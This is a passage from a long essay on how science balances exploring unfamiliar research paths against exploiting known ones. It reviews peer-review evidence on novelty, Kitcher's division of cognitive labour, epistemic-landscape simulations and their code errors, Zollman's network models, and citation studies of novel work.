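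The papers with the best averages finished 6.6 percentile points above the lottery. Those with only one enthusiastic reviewer finished 1.1 points below it, a difference small enough to be chance. Wang also matched papers with identical average scores, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was only 0.17 points.

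This suggests that reviewers' judgement can help distinguish even among the papers they reject, and that a funder learns more from the whole panel than from its most excited member. But Wang could find citation records for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. The comparison also uses average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for rare, exceptional results. A rule could find more of those than a lottery would, even if it did no better on average. And these reviewers read finished papers, which should be easier to judge than directions nobody has tried.

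### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

Random errors make the favourite look better than it is, but they don't push a field towards known paths in particular, the way a consistent bias against novelty would. Such a bias is hard to establish, because low marks for novel proposals might be accurate.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how experts judge proposals by running a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Because the assignment was random, this difference can't come from experts receiving worse proposals. Boudreau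 and colleagues think experts notice more problems.

The researchers measured novelty using the medical keywords that a librarian had assigned to each proposal. They counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for differences in topic, author and presentation, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of this gap came from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

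That is a big penalty on a ten-point scale, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the finding about experts. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so the result depends on statistical controls. Without them, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be chance. The researchers also had the necessary data for only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each, which is few for a model with so many controls. They concede that they can't rule out that novel proposals really are worse on average.

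More recently, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied which grants won renewal in 103,164 rounds of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from previous topics, and whether the work differed from what others in the field were doing. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth, depending on the measure, but more novel grants were more likely to win renewal.

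This doesn't directly contradict the medical school result. Every grant in the renewal data had already won funding once, so its reviewers could see what the first round had produced. Reviewers might well dislike novelty in a proposal but like it once it has worked. The lower renewal rates for risky work could also be justified. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the rates are too low, partly because, among renewed grants, later patents cited the risky ones more often than the safer ones.

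Averaging scores may disadvantage novel work even if no reviewer dislikes it. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that fund the highest averages tend to pass them over. But Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed about as much over less novel papers as over more novel ones.

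Reviewers can undervalue a familiar path too. The immunologist James Allison had spent years on antibodies that release a brake on the immune system so it can attack cancer. By the mid-2000s, doctors had grown sceptical of cancer immunotherapy because other versions of it had disappointed them, and drug companies weren't interested. Allison continued with a small biotech company, and regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011. Franzoni and Stephan use this case to argue that staying on a path can be the risky choice.

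### Galvani, Volta and the battery

Historical cases seem to fill a gap in grant data because they include discoveries that founded whole fields. Leverage Research, an organisation that studies how sciences begin, describes in detail one such discovery from the late eighteenth century.

The Italian physician Luigi Galvani was investigating how electricity affects animal bodies. He hung dissected frog legs on iron hooks, touched them with another piece of metal, and saw them twitch. He concluded that the charge came from an electrical fluid in the frog itself, which he called animal electricity.

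Alessandro Volta, a physicist and chemist, came to suspect the metals instead. He thought two different metals could produce a charge when connected by a conductor, such as a frog's leg. To test this without the frog, he had to detect a very weak current. Other experimenters looked for sparks or felt for shocks, but a weak current usually produced neither. Volta knew that electricity on the tongue tastes bitter, so he put pairs of metals against his tongue. Some pairs produced the taste, and he concluded that the current came from the metals.

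He then stacked zinc and copper in alternating layers, with cloth or cardboard soaked in brine between them. This stack, the voltaic pile, produced a strong, steady current and was the ancestor of the modern battery.

Before Volta took up Galvani's work on frogs, a reviewer would have had little reason to predict that it would lead to the battery. Galvani's explanation of why the frogs' muscles twitched was mostly wrong, although nerves and muscles do carry electrical signals, and his dispute with Volta also helped found the study of them. The methods were crude too, and Volta used his own tongue as a measuring instrument. A reviewer could have correctly identified these flaws and still have been wrong to reject the project.

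Like the stories Kuhn and Flexner tell, this one can't show how often such paths succeed. Leverage Research is open about choosing its cases by starting with sciences that work well and tracing them back to their first discoveries. That makes sense for studying how successful researchers worked, but estimating a success rate from these cases would be *survivorship bias*, which means judging all attempts by the ones that succeeded.

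Counting founding discoveries doesn't show which paths are more likely to succeed, because the count leaves out failed attempts. Suppose a historian collects 100 founding discoveries and finds that 80 came from unfamiliar paths and 20 from known ones. If researchers had made 9,500 attempts on unfamiliar paths and 500 on known ones, the success rates would be 0.8 per cent and 4 per cent. The known paths would be almost five times as productive, even though they produced a quarter as many discoveries. To calculate a success rate, somebody has to list the attempts before knowing how they turned out. Even a complete search of the published record wouldn't provide that list, because many failed projects are never published.

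Adding more successes doesn't solve the problem. In *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, an online discussion, a self-described amateur historian points out that a century of gradual improvements to steam engines preceded thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. In medicine, by contrast, practical advances such as the cowpox vaccine and remedies for scurvy had limited reach until studies of microbes led to germ theory. The contributor concludes that great advances often come from gradual improvement and often from outside it. That is probably true, but the contributor is counting only successes.

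### Judging promise without a paradigm

The grant and conference studies do include failures, at least among funded grants and rejected papers. But they all come from fields with established methods, journals and measures of success. NIH reviewers largely agree about what a well-designed experiment is, yet they predict results only weakly. Reviewers in a field without a paradigm have less to base their predictions on, so we should expect them to predict less accurately.

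Even an established field may lack a common scale for judging work in its different areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that the same score does not have the same meaning for acceptance in different areas of machine learning. A funder who compares ratings from rival schools has a harder version of this problem, because the schools also disagree about what counts as good work.

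We couldn't easily check reviewers' predictions in a field without a paradigm either. Citations are an imperfect measure of value in any field, but where each school mainly cites itself, they would partly measure the school's size. Reviewers who favoured the largest school would then seem to have predicted well.

Trials become less reliable for the same reason. In 1643, Antonius Rheita announced that he had seen new satellites around Jupiter and Saturn. When other astronomers couldn't find them, he replied that only his new, more powerful telescope could show them. Telescopes were handmade and varied in quality, so a failed attempt to see the satellites proved little. According to Leverage Research, the dispute lasted until 1647, when Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have an even stronger telescope, convinced astronomers that the satellites were fixed stars.

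So the known path's reputation and the trial of the unfamiliar one both become less reliable, and a modest change in either can reverse the choice. Suppose we decide that half of the known path's lead is illusory and lower its expected yield from 0.5 to 0.4 a year. A trial that is right 70 per cent of the time, which was worthless before, is now worth running over four years or more. But if its accuracy also falls to 60 per cent, it is worthless again.

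Which effect is larger depends on the path, because some successes are much easier to recognise than others. Physicists could argue for years about whether the frog or the metals produced the electricity, but anyone who built Volta's pile could feel the current. A funder in a young field who can't trust the field's ratings should prefer unfamiliar paths where a success would be as hard to dispute as the current from Volta's pile.

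## How should a field divide its researchers?

A field might do badly if all its researchers worked on the best path, even if they could all tell which path that was. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher illustrated this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with the end of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory in 1774, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher imagined that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 just before noon on 23 April 1787, and that an experiment by Lavoisier at noon reversed the two figures. If every chemist simply followed the evidence, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and all stopped once they heard the result, though a shift of 0.02 is a poor reason to move a whole field.

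The *division of cognitive labour* is the way a scientific community spreads its members over different approaches. Kitcher thought chemists were better off because Joseph Priestley and a few others gave the phlogiston theory every chance to succeed, although Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long. He said the same of the few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Priestley turned out to be wrong and du Toit right, but both fields had a reason to want someone working on the approach that looked less promising.

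### Ten researchers looking for one answer

In the earlier example with ten teams, a single team was enough to settle whether a path was sound. More often, each additional person on a path helps, but less than the one before.

Suppose a field is looking for one answer, and at most one of two paths leads to it. The known path is right with probability 0.6 and the unfamiliar path with probability 0.3. Each researcher on the right path has a 20 per cent chance of finding the answer, independently of the others. A group of n researchers therefore has a 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ) chance of finding the answer on the known path, or a 0.3(1 − 0.8ⁿ) chance on the unfamiliar path. Since the paths can't both be right, the field's overall chance is the sum of the chances for the groups on each path.

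| On the known path | On the unfamiliar path | Chance of finding the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% |
| 9 | 1 | 58% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 5 | 61% |
| 3 | 7 | 53% |
| 0 | 10 | 27% |

A researcher is twice as likely to be on the right path if she chooses the known one. But if all ten choose it for that reason, the field has a 54 per cent chance of success. Dividing them between the two paths could raise that to 62 per cent, because the tenth person on the known path adds only 1.6 percentage points, while the first person on the unfamiliar path adds 6.

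Kitcher worked out the best split for returns of this shape. If a path with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), and N people are available, the number on the better path should be

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the prospects of the better and the worse path, and k measures how quickly a path responds to extra people. It follows that the better path should have (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k more people than the other. The size of the field doesn't appear in that expression. In our example k is about 0.22, so the gap should be about three people, however many researchers there are.

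Three researchers should therefore all take the known path, and a hundred should divide 52 to 48. The choice hardly matters for the four researchers with a year's funding, who have a 35.4 per cent chance if they all take the known path and a 35.3 per cent chance if one of them leaves it.

In a large field, a near-equal split is best only because an extra person makes almost no difference on either path, so this is weak support for equal effort. A hundred researchers have a 90.0 per cent chance of success if they divide 52 to 48, 89.7 per cent if they divide 80 to 20, and 60 per cent if they all stay on the known path. The unfamiliar path should therefore have enough people to test it properly, but it doesn't need as many as the known one.

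The answer also changes if there are several unfamiliar paths. Suppose the 30 per cent is split evenly among ten of them, so each has a 3 per cent chance of being right. The first person on any of these paths adds only 0.6 percentage points, so a field should put fourteen people on the known path before it sends anyone elsewhere. With ten researchers, nobody should explore. With a hundred, about 21 should stay on the known path and the other 79 should spread over the unfamiliar ones. The share of researchers who should explore therefore depends on the size of the field, even if the paths and their chances stay the same.

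A field choosing between rival theories also has to consider what it loses by backing the wrong one. Suppose one theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true and its rival 40 per cent. If everyone works on the true theory, the field gains 1, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses 1. Backing the favourite is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the field divides its researchers between the two, it gains 0.5 if it settles the dispute and nothing if it doesn't. With a 70 per cent chance of settling it, dividing is worth 0.35, which is better than backing the favourite. With a 30 per cent chance, dividing is worth only 0.15, and backing the favourite is better. Kitcher made the optimistic assumption that only a true theory can overcome all its problems, so a settled dispute is always settled correctly. A field without shared standards will probably settle fewer disputes, and settle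 some of them wrongly.

### Credit as a reason to spread out

No central authority assigns a field's researchers to paths. Kitcher suggested that ambition might help divide them instead. He imagined a community of egoists who all want a prize for finding the answer. If a path succeeds, everyone on it has an equal chance of getting the prize.

In our example, ten researchers on the known path each have a 5.4 per cent chance of the prize. A researcher who moves to the unfamiliar path alone has a 6 per cent chance, so she moves. A second researcher would lower her chance from 5.8 to 5.4 per cent by following, so she stays. The field settles with nine researchers on the known path and one on the unfamiliar path. Its chance of success rises from 54 to 58 per cent, about half the possible gain, without anyone having to consider the good of the field. A hundred such researchers would settle with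 67 on the known path and 33 on the unfamiliar one, which is almost as good as the best split.

Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, studied science's practice of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule suits discoveries that are worth little the second time. If two research paths might both succeed, people on the weaker one risk coming second and getting little or no credit, so the rule draws more people to the stronger path than a rule that credited everyone who succeeded. Credit can therefore concentrate researchers on one path as well as spread them across several.

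*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) points out that models like these assume scientists know how many people are on each path and how likely each path is to succeed. If researchers slightly underrate an unfamiliar path, ambition may not lead any of them to try it. For example, if the ten researchers put the unfamiliar path's chance of success at 25 per cent instead of 30, a lone explorer expects a 5 per cent chance of the prize, and nobody leaves the known path.

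Ambition also fails to spread researchers out when a path yields little until several people are on it. Kitcher studied returns that start slowly, rise quickly once a path has enough people, and then level off. Suppose thirty researchers are all on the known path, and either path reaches its full prospects with ten people. Each researcher has a 2 per cent chance of the prize. On Kitcher's formula, anyone who switched paths alone would have only a 0.8 per cent chance, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory director takes two students with her, each of the three has about a 2.2 per cent chance. Others then have a reason to join them, and the field settles with twenty people on the known path and ten on the other, which raises its chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent.

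Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy can make a field more flexible. This is an advantage of large laboratories, though the director has to pick a path worth moving to. Moving established researchers is hard in any case. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* discusses the practical difficulties of shifting scientists from one method to another, and therefore stresses well-planned training and recruitment. A newcomer who hasn't yet learned either method has less to give up.

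### Mavericks and followers on a landscape

The researchers in Kitcher's model all seek the same answer. In most fields, people work on the same broad topic with different questions and methods, and one group's discovery doesn't end the search for the others. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated this more common situation in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*.

An *epistemic landscape* is a map on which each point represents a research approach, meaning a combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The height of a point shows the significance of what that approach would find. Weisberg and Muldoon used a grid of 101 by 101 squares that was mostly flat, with two hills. Their simulated scientists started on the flat ground, couldn't see the hills, and moved one square at a time.

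Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls climbed whenever they found a slope and ignored everyone else. Followers preferred squares that others had already visited. Mavericks avoided those squares in favour of new ones. Four hundred mavericks found more than 90 per cent of the significant approaches within 200 rounds, while four hundred followers never found more than 17 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks "vastly outperform the other strategies" and also stimulate followers to discover more.

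In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in the original code for two of the three strategies. These errors undermine what would otherwise be a strong argument for exploring. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time, although under the published rule they would have walked mostly in straight lines. Ten scientists who wandered at random found both peaks about 24 times as fast.

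The followers had a worse problem. They were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was more significant than their own, but a one-symbol error in the code also let them move to an equally significant one. On flat ground, the square a follower had just left was always equal, so the follower stepped back and forth for the rest of the run. Most of the few followers that climbed a hill had started at its foot.

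Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto rewrote the model in another programming language and got the original results, because they used the followers' rule from the original code. They noticed the same discrepancy between the code and the published rule, and found that small changes to the rules could alter the results considerably. Repeating a simulation on a different computer system can rule out some kinds of error, but it won't reveal that the rules were wrong.

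Alexander and colleagues ran the three strategies again with the errors corrected.

| Strategy | Runs in which 10 scientists found both peaks | Median steps for 100 scientists to find both peaks | Share of significant approaches that 100 scientists explored in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 75% | 54 | 37% |
| Followers | 79% | 52 | 23% |
| Controls | 100% | 41 | 67% |

The mavericks no longer had a large advantage. They still explored more of the hills than followers did, but the controls, who ignored everyone else, explored more than either group.

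The coding errors also made mixing the two types look beneficial. They left followers so badly stuck that mavericks seemed to rescue them. Alexander and colleagues counted each type's discoveries separately and found that one hundred followers on their own explored 23 per cent of the significant approaches in 1,000 steps. With fifty mavericks added, the followers explored 21 per cent. The mixed group did better overall only because of the mavericks' own discoveries, and the mavericks found less as the number of followers grew.

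A field can divide its labour by having its members work on different approaches, or by having them choose approaches in different ways, as mavericks and followers do. The two are easy to confuse, but Alexander and colleagues showed that a field can have the first without the second. They simulated scientists who all followed the same rule of steering away from any colleague who came too close. A group of 100 found both peaks in a median of 37 steps, faster than any other group in the table. They had a slight advantage, because on a hill they occasionally guessed the way to the top. Even so, it seems that a field may not need a special class of adventurous people if everyone takes some care not to crowd the others.

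These results all come from a smooth landscape with two hills, where an approach close to a good one is usually good too. To test a rougher landscape, Alexander and colleagues represented a scientist's approach as a list of up to 96 propositions that she accepts or rejects. The value of accepting one proposition could depend on which others she accepted. At each step she reversed her position on one proposition at random, and kept the change if it raised the total value of her approach. In some runs, whenever one scientist made an improvement, all the others copied it.

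When similar combinations had similar values, copying made progress much faster. In one setting, the scientists needed about 250 steps on average with copying and nearly 1,000 when they worked alone. When similar combinations had unrelated values, copying made essentially no difference to their final results. A change that helps one scientist may do nothing for another, or harm her, if their other beliefs differ. For example, a new dye might give clear results under one laboratory's microscope and useless ones under another's.

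The rough landscape seems closer to a field without a paradigm, where rival schools share few background beliefs. If so, researchers can't count on discoveries in one school being useful in another, which weakens one of the main reasons for paying somebody else to explore. But nobody knows how rough any real landscape is, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

They also raise a problem for mavericks that matters more in a young field than in a mature one. If scientists sometimes misjudge an approach, a maverick who avoids everything others have tried may miss a peak for a very long time because an earlier visitor reported finding nothing there. Some unfamiliar paths deserve a second attempt, which a strict preference for novelty rules out.

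### When explorers help and when they don't

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, thought the original model was unfair to followers for another reason. They spent much of their time repeating work that others had finished, which added nothing in the model. Real scientists who take up someone else's idea do something new with it, as the economist John Hicks did with Keynes's *General Theory*.

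In Thoma's version, nobody deliberately repeats finished work. Explorers move as far as they can from what others have done, while extractors choose the untried approach closest to somebody else's best discovery. She also varied how far scientists could see, which represents how much they know about other people's work, and how far they could move, which represents how easily they can take up a new approach.

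When researchers could see and move only one square, all-explorer groups did best for most of the search. After 50 rounds, a group of forty explorers had found 15 per cent of the total significance, while a group with equal numbers of explorers and extractors had found 8 per cent. The extractors rarely came across a successful explorer's trail to follow.

Mixed groups did best at ranges of three squares or more, and their advantage grew as the range increased to ten. Mixing also made the outcome more predictable. At a range of ten, the standard deviation in how much groups had found after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for groups of extractors and 3.1 for groups with 40 per cent explorers. When scientists could see and move anywhere, mixed groups were still better than uniform ones, but all of them were slower than at a range of ten, apparently because the extractors rushed to the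 higher hill and neglected the lower one.

This is better support for a mixture than the original model gave, but explorers help others only if the others hear about their discoveries, understand them and can use them. In a pre-paradigmatic field, members of rival schools often can't do any of these things. A funder who pays for explorers in such a field may also have to pay for surveys, translations between frameworks, and visits between groups so that other schools can use the discoveries.

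In the mixed groups at a range of ten, extractors were also more than four times as productive as explorers. Thoma concluded that people will need a reason to explore other than the significance of their own findings, such as prestige, money or the thrill of doing something new. A funder who compared the two types by their own output would cut the explorers, which would slow the whole group.

A simulation can show that a policy would succeed under stated assumptions, and it can refute a claim that the policy always succeeds or never does. It can also show which assumption an argument depends on, as Thoma's did when she varied how far scientists could move. But it can't show how often real fields satisfy the assumptions. Nobody has measured the shape of a research landscape or how far scientists move across one, so the share of explorers that does best in a simulation is not an estimate of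 the share that a field should have.

### When everyone sees the same results

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each path's chance of success from the start. In a bandit problem, people have to learn the chances by trying the options, and researchers in a community can also learn from each other's trials. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman argued that researchers can learn from each other too quickly.

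One of his cases is the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients failed to find any, and most researchers gave up the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Because so many people had believed the 1954 study, hardly anyone was left doing work that would have exposed its error.

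Zollman's model has the same structure. Scientists choose between two methods, and each uses the one she currently thinks is better. If the better method happens to do badly in early trials and everyone learns of those results, they all drop it, and nobody collects the data that would change their minds.

Less communication between researchers can help. In a simple example, an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on one patient, and will drop it if fewer than half of the patients they know about recover. If all ten share their results, there is a 17 per cent chance that they all drop the better treatment. If they form two groups of five and share results only within each group, each group has a 32 per cent chance of dropping it, because results from five patients are less reliable than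 results from ten. But the chance that both groups drop it is only 10 per cent. Otherwise, at least one group continues and can later persuade the other if it has stopped.

Separating the groups can harm patients. There is a 43 per cent chance that exactly one of the groups drops the new treatment, in which case its patients get the worse one until the group learns that the new treatment is better. If the new treatment had been worse than the old one, the separate groups would also have been slower to reject it.

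In Zollman's simulations, a field could preserve variety long enough to find the better method either by limiting how widely scientists shared results or by having scientists with stubborn initial opinions. If it did both, scientists could disagree for so long that the field didn't settle on that method. Zollman was therefore defending only temporary variety. Pre-paradigmatic fields already have plenty of stubborn people in schools that seldom talk to each other, so on this model they may have too much separation.

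In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that reduced communication helps only when learning is hard, that is, when the two options are close in quality, the samples are small and the community has few members. Otherwise, it mostly slows people down. In the treatment example, if the new treatment cured 80 per cent of patients, ten doctors who shared everything would wrongly drop it less than 1 per cent of the time, so separating them could improve very little.

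Young fields tend to have few people and little data, so the effect may be more common there. But if it also requires the options to be nearly equal, a field that settles on the wrong one loses little. Asking researchers to withhold their results because of this effect would be a mistake.

### Leaving exploration to others

Sharing results creates another difficulty, which concerns motives. In the earlier example, the known path yields 0.5 a year and the unfamiliar one has a 30 per cent chance of yielding 1. Over two years, trying the unfamiliar path first yields 0.05 less on average than staying on the known one, so a researcher who counts only her own results shouldn't try it.

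Now suppose she has nine colleagues who will hear how her trial went. If the path is good, they can all move to it in the second year, so each can expect to gain 0.15. She can expect to lose 0.05 by running the trial, while the other nine gain 1.35 between them. The group should therefore want somebody to explore, but nobody in it has a reason to volunteer.

Over three years, exploring is worthwhile even for a researcher on her own, since she can expect to gain 0.1. But she gains 0.3 without taking any risk if a colleague explores instead, so each researcher may wait for another to begin.

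*Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman 2016) simulates scientists who learn from each other and each choose how often to try an option that looks inferior. When each scientist chose the rate that was best for herself, given what the others were doing, the community explored less than was best for it. This supports March's view that ordinary learning leads to too little exploration, but for a different reason. In March's account, organisations misjudge what exploring is worth, whereas these scientists may judge it correctly and still leave it to someone else.

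The obvious remedy is to give explorers a larger share of the rewards that follow from their work, but Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2024) explain in *Rationalizing Risk Aversion in Science* why this is difficult. A scientific community can see whether a project succeeded, but it can't easily see how risky the project was or how hard anyone worked on it. A researcher without results may have taken a sensible risk or done very little. If the community rewards people well after failures, it also rewards those who didn't try. If it rewards only success, people work harder but choose projects that are likely to succeed.

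Suppose a safe project succeeds 90 per cent of the time and is worth 1, while a risky one succeeds 20 per cent of the time and is worth 10. On average, the risky project is worth more than twice as much, 2 against 0.9. But if researchers are paid in proportion to the value of what they find, most won't choose it, because ten times the pay doesn't make them ten times as well off. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of their pay, the safe project gives them 0.9 on average and the risky one 0.63. To make the two equally attractive, the community would have to pay about twenty times as much for a risky success as for a safe one, and four in five researchers who tried the risky project would still get nothing.

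Gross and Bergstrom conclude that large enough prizes could lead scientists to take more risks and speed up science, but would leave them worse off. Scientists largely decide how to distribute rewards in science, so they are unlikely to choose such a scheme.

Their argument gives a practical use to equal esteem, which means judging work by how well people did it. If colleagues can recognise when failed work was done competently, they can reward the effort without requiring success, and the conflict between effort and risk largely disappears. A field without a paradigm may have the most to gain from this, but it is poorly equipped to do it because it lacks shared standards for good work.

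A field can also drift towards safe work without anybody choosing it. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), O'Connor treated a scientific community as a population in which successful laboratories train more of the people who found new ones. This process can favour risky science, because one great success may produce many students. But students can usually continue a safe programme, while a lucky success is hard to repeat.

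For example, suppose a safe laboratory always produces one successor, while a risky laboratory produces ten successors one time in five and otherwise none, for an average of two. If all the successors of risky laboratories can work the same way, risky laboratories double in number each generation while safe ones only replace themselves. If only 40 per cent can, each risky laboratory produces an average of 0.8 risky successors, and risky laboratories slowly die out even though each is still more productive than a safe one. A funder would have to keep bringing in new explorers from outside the existing risky laboratories, since rewarding discoveries more generously wouldn't stop the decline.

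### A simulated community of careers

The models so far leave out most of what happens to a researcher between choosing a path and getting credit for it. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole careers, using a language model (a program trained to produce text) to make each researcher's decisions. Every simulated year, the researchers chose directions, submitted papers, reviewed each other's work and applied for grants. Each began with 100 units of money and spent 10 for each year they worked on a project. A grant brought in 20, and anyone who ran out of money had to leave.

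Explorers made long moves into new areas, exploiters continued along established lines, and cautious explorers often moved to new topics close to what they already knew. The table gives the results after ten years.

| | Explorers | Cautious explorers | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 29.8% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Chance of at least one highly cited paper | 62% | 84% | 81% |
| Still active in the tenth year | 41% | about 53% | about 53% |

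Cautious explorers had their papers accepted slightly less often but were slightly more likely to write a highly cited one. Explorers did worst on every measure. Across all three types, papers that departed furthest from their authors' recent work had a 21.8 per cent chance of acceptance, compared with 48.0 per cent for those that departed least. If accepted, however, the papers that departed furthest got about twice as many citations within three years.

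We can't tell from these figures whether exploring leads to more discoveries, because nobody in the simulation discovered anything. The researchers submitted existing computer science papers chosen to match their direction. They had a fixed list of 53 directions, so no one could open up a new one. A single language model made all the decisions, including the reviewers', and the reviewers saw only a title, an abstract and a list of topics. If that model is biased against a certain kind of paper, all the reviewers will share the bias.

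The simulation is more informative about how a field's rules affect who stays in it. Jin and colleagues ran ten sets of matched communities that differed only in their mix of researchers. Communities with many explorers covered more topics at first, but later became less varied because so many explorers ran out of money. Communities in which three out of five researchers were cautious explorers stayed the most varied over the ten years, and ended with an average of 8.5 more active directions than communities made up mostly of exploiters. Jin and colleagues infer that anyone who encourages exploration should also help explorers stay in the field, but they didn't test a way to do this.

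## What papers, careers and grants show about exploring

Simulated scientists explore a landscape that someone designed, but real scientists have left records of what they tried. Databases list which earlier work each paper drew on, which topics each scientist moved between, and how often others cited the results. Several groups have used these records to check whether exploring leads to success. Nearly all of them measure success by citations, and they can study only published work.

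### New combinations of sources

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined 1,056,936 articles published in 2001, from every discipline. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher if the two journals had little in common. Only 11 per cent of articles made any new pairing. Wang and colleagues called the top-scoring 1 per cent in each field highly novel, and tracked citations to all the articles for 14 years.

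Citations to highly novel papers were 15 per cent more spread out than citations to papers with no new pairing. Highly novel papers also had 40 per cent higher odds of being a big hit, meaning one of the most cited 1 per cent in their field and year. A big hit is still unlikely, because if an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.4 per cent.

Part of the benefit went to other researchers. The odds of being cited by someone else's highly cited paper were 26 per cent higher for highly novel papers than for ordinary papers with the same number of citations.

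The benefit also took years to appear. In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They became more likely in the fourth year, and the gap then widened. Moderately novel papers, which made a new pairing but fell outside the top 1 per cent for novelty, had no clear advantage until at least the ninth year.

A funder who judged 2001 papers by their citations through 2003 would therefore have concluded that highly novel work was less likely than ordinary work to produce a big hit. Delay also matters to anyone deciding whether to stay on a path. If the four researchers needed four years to learn whether their unfamiliar path was good, trying it first would be worthwhile only over ten years or more.

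The main reason to doubt this is that projects that failed completely left no paper. If unusual combinations fail more often, the 1.4 per cent is too high. The advantage would disappear if an unusual project were about 28 per cent less likely to be published than an ordinary one, which seems plausible. Citing a new pair of journals is also a mild kind of exploration, since a paper can do that while working on a problem that everyone in its field recognises.

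### Which chemicals scientists choose to study

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, looked more directly at what scientists chose to work on. They took about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers and linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same paper. A scientist could repeat an existing link, make a new link between two known chemicals, or add a chemical that nobody had studied.

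Rarer choices earned more citations, but their citation counts were less predictable. Foster and colleagues calculated how often each kind of project would have to succeed for the extra citations to be worth the risk. The last column of the table applies their method to a made-up case in which 80 per cent of projects on known links reach publication.

| Choice | Share of published links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per paper, 1983–2002 | Chance of publication needed to break even |
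|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | 80% (assumed) |
| Make a new link | 12.4% | 11.00 | 61% |
| Add a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 52% |

A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should work on a new chemical only if she has at least a 52 per cent chance of publishing the result. Foster and colleagues thought the real chance was probably lower, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk. Their guess is reasonable, but the database contains no failed projects, so they couldn't measure how often each kind fails.

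They looked at prizes to explain why anyone takes the risk. Scientists who had won at least one of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did, and the most cited papers also contained more new chemicals and links. Some scientists may therefore be gambling on extraordinary recognition. But a list of winners leaves out the people who made the same gamble and lost, so it can't show that the gamble was a good one.

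Foster and colleagues also argued that scientists were missing more and more opportunities, even if they could dismiss most of the possible new links without an experiment. There were 22 possible new links for every known one in 1983 and 188 in 2008, yet the share of published links that were new hardly changed. These figures don't clearly show a missed opportunity, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of chemicals. A hundred chemicals make 4,950 pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. Nobody could keep up with that growth, and the count doesn't show how many of the pairs are worth testing.

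In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) used millions of papers and patents to estimate how biomedical scientists choose which chemical relationships to study. To find out which choices would be best for science as a whole, they simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network of these relationships and compared how efficiently each one uncovered it. Real scientists mostly stayed close to molecules that were already important, and became more cautious over time. That suits a career that needs steady output, but riskier strategies uncovered a mature network much more efficiently. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery, because fewer people would have repeated them.

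However, Rzhetsky and colleagues found that the cautious strategy was efficient at the beginning, when scientists knew little of the network. This is probably because there is still plenty to find around the first few important molecules, and scientists need to look further only after they have found most of it. If young fields work the same way, scientists in them have less reason to explore widely than scientists in mature fields. But biomedical scientists had good reasons for thinking certain molecules were important, and scientists in a field without a paradigm may not have similar reasons for choosing where to start.

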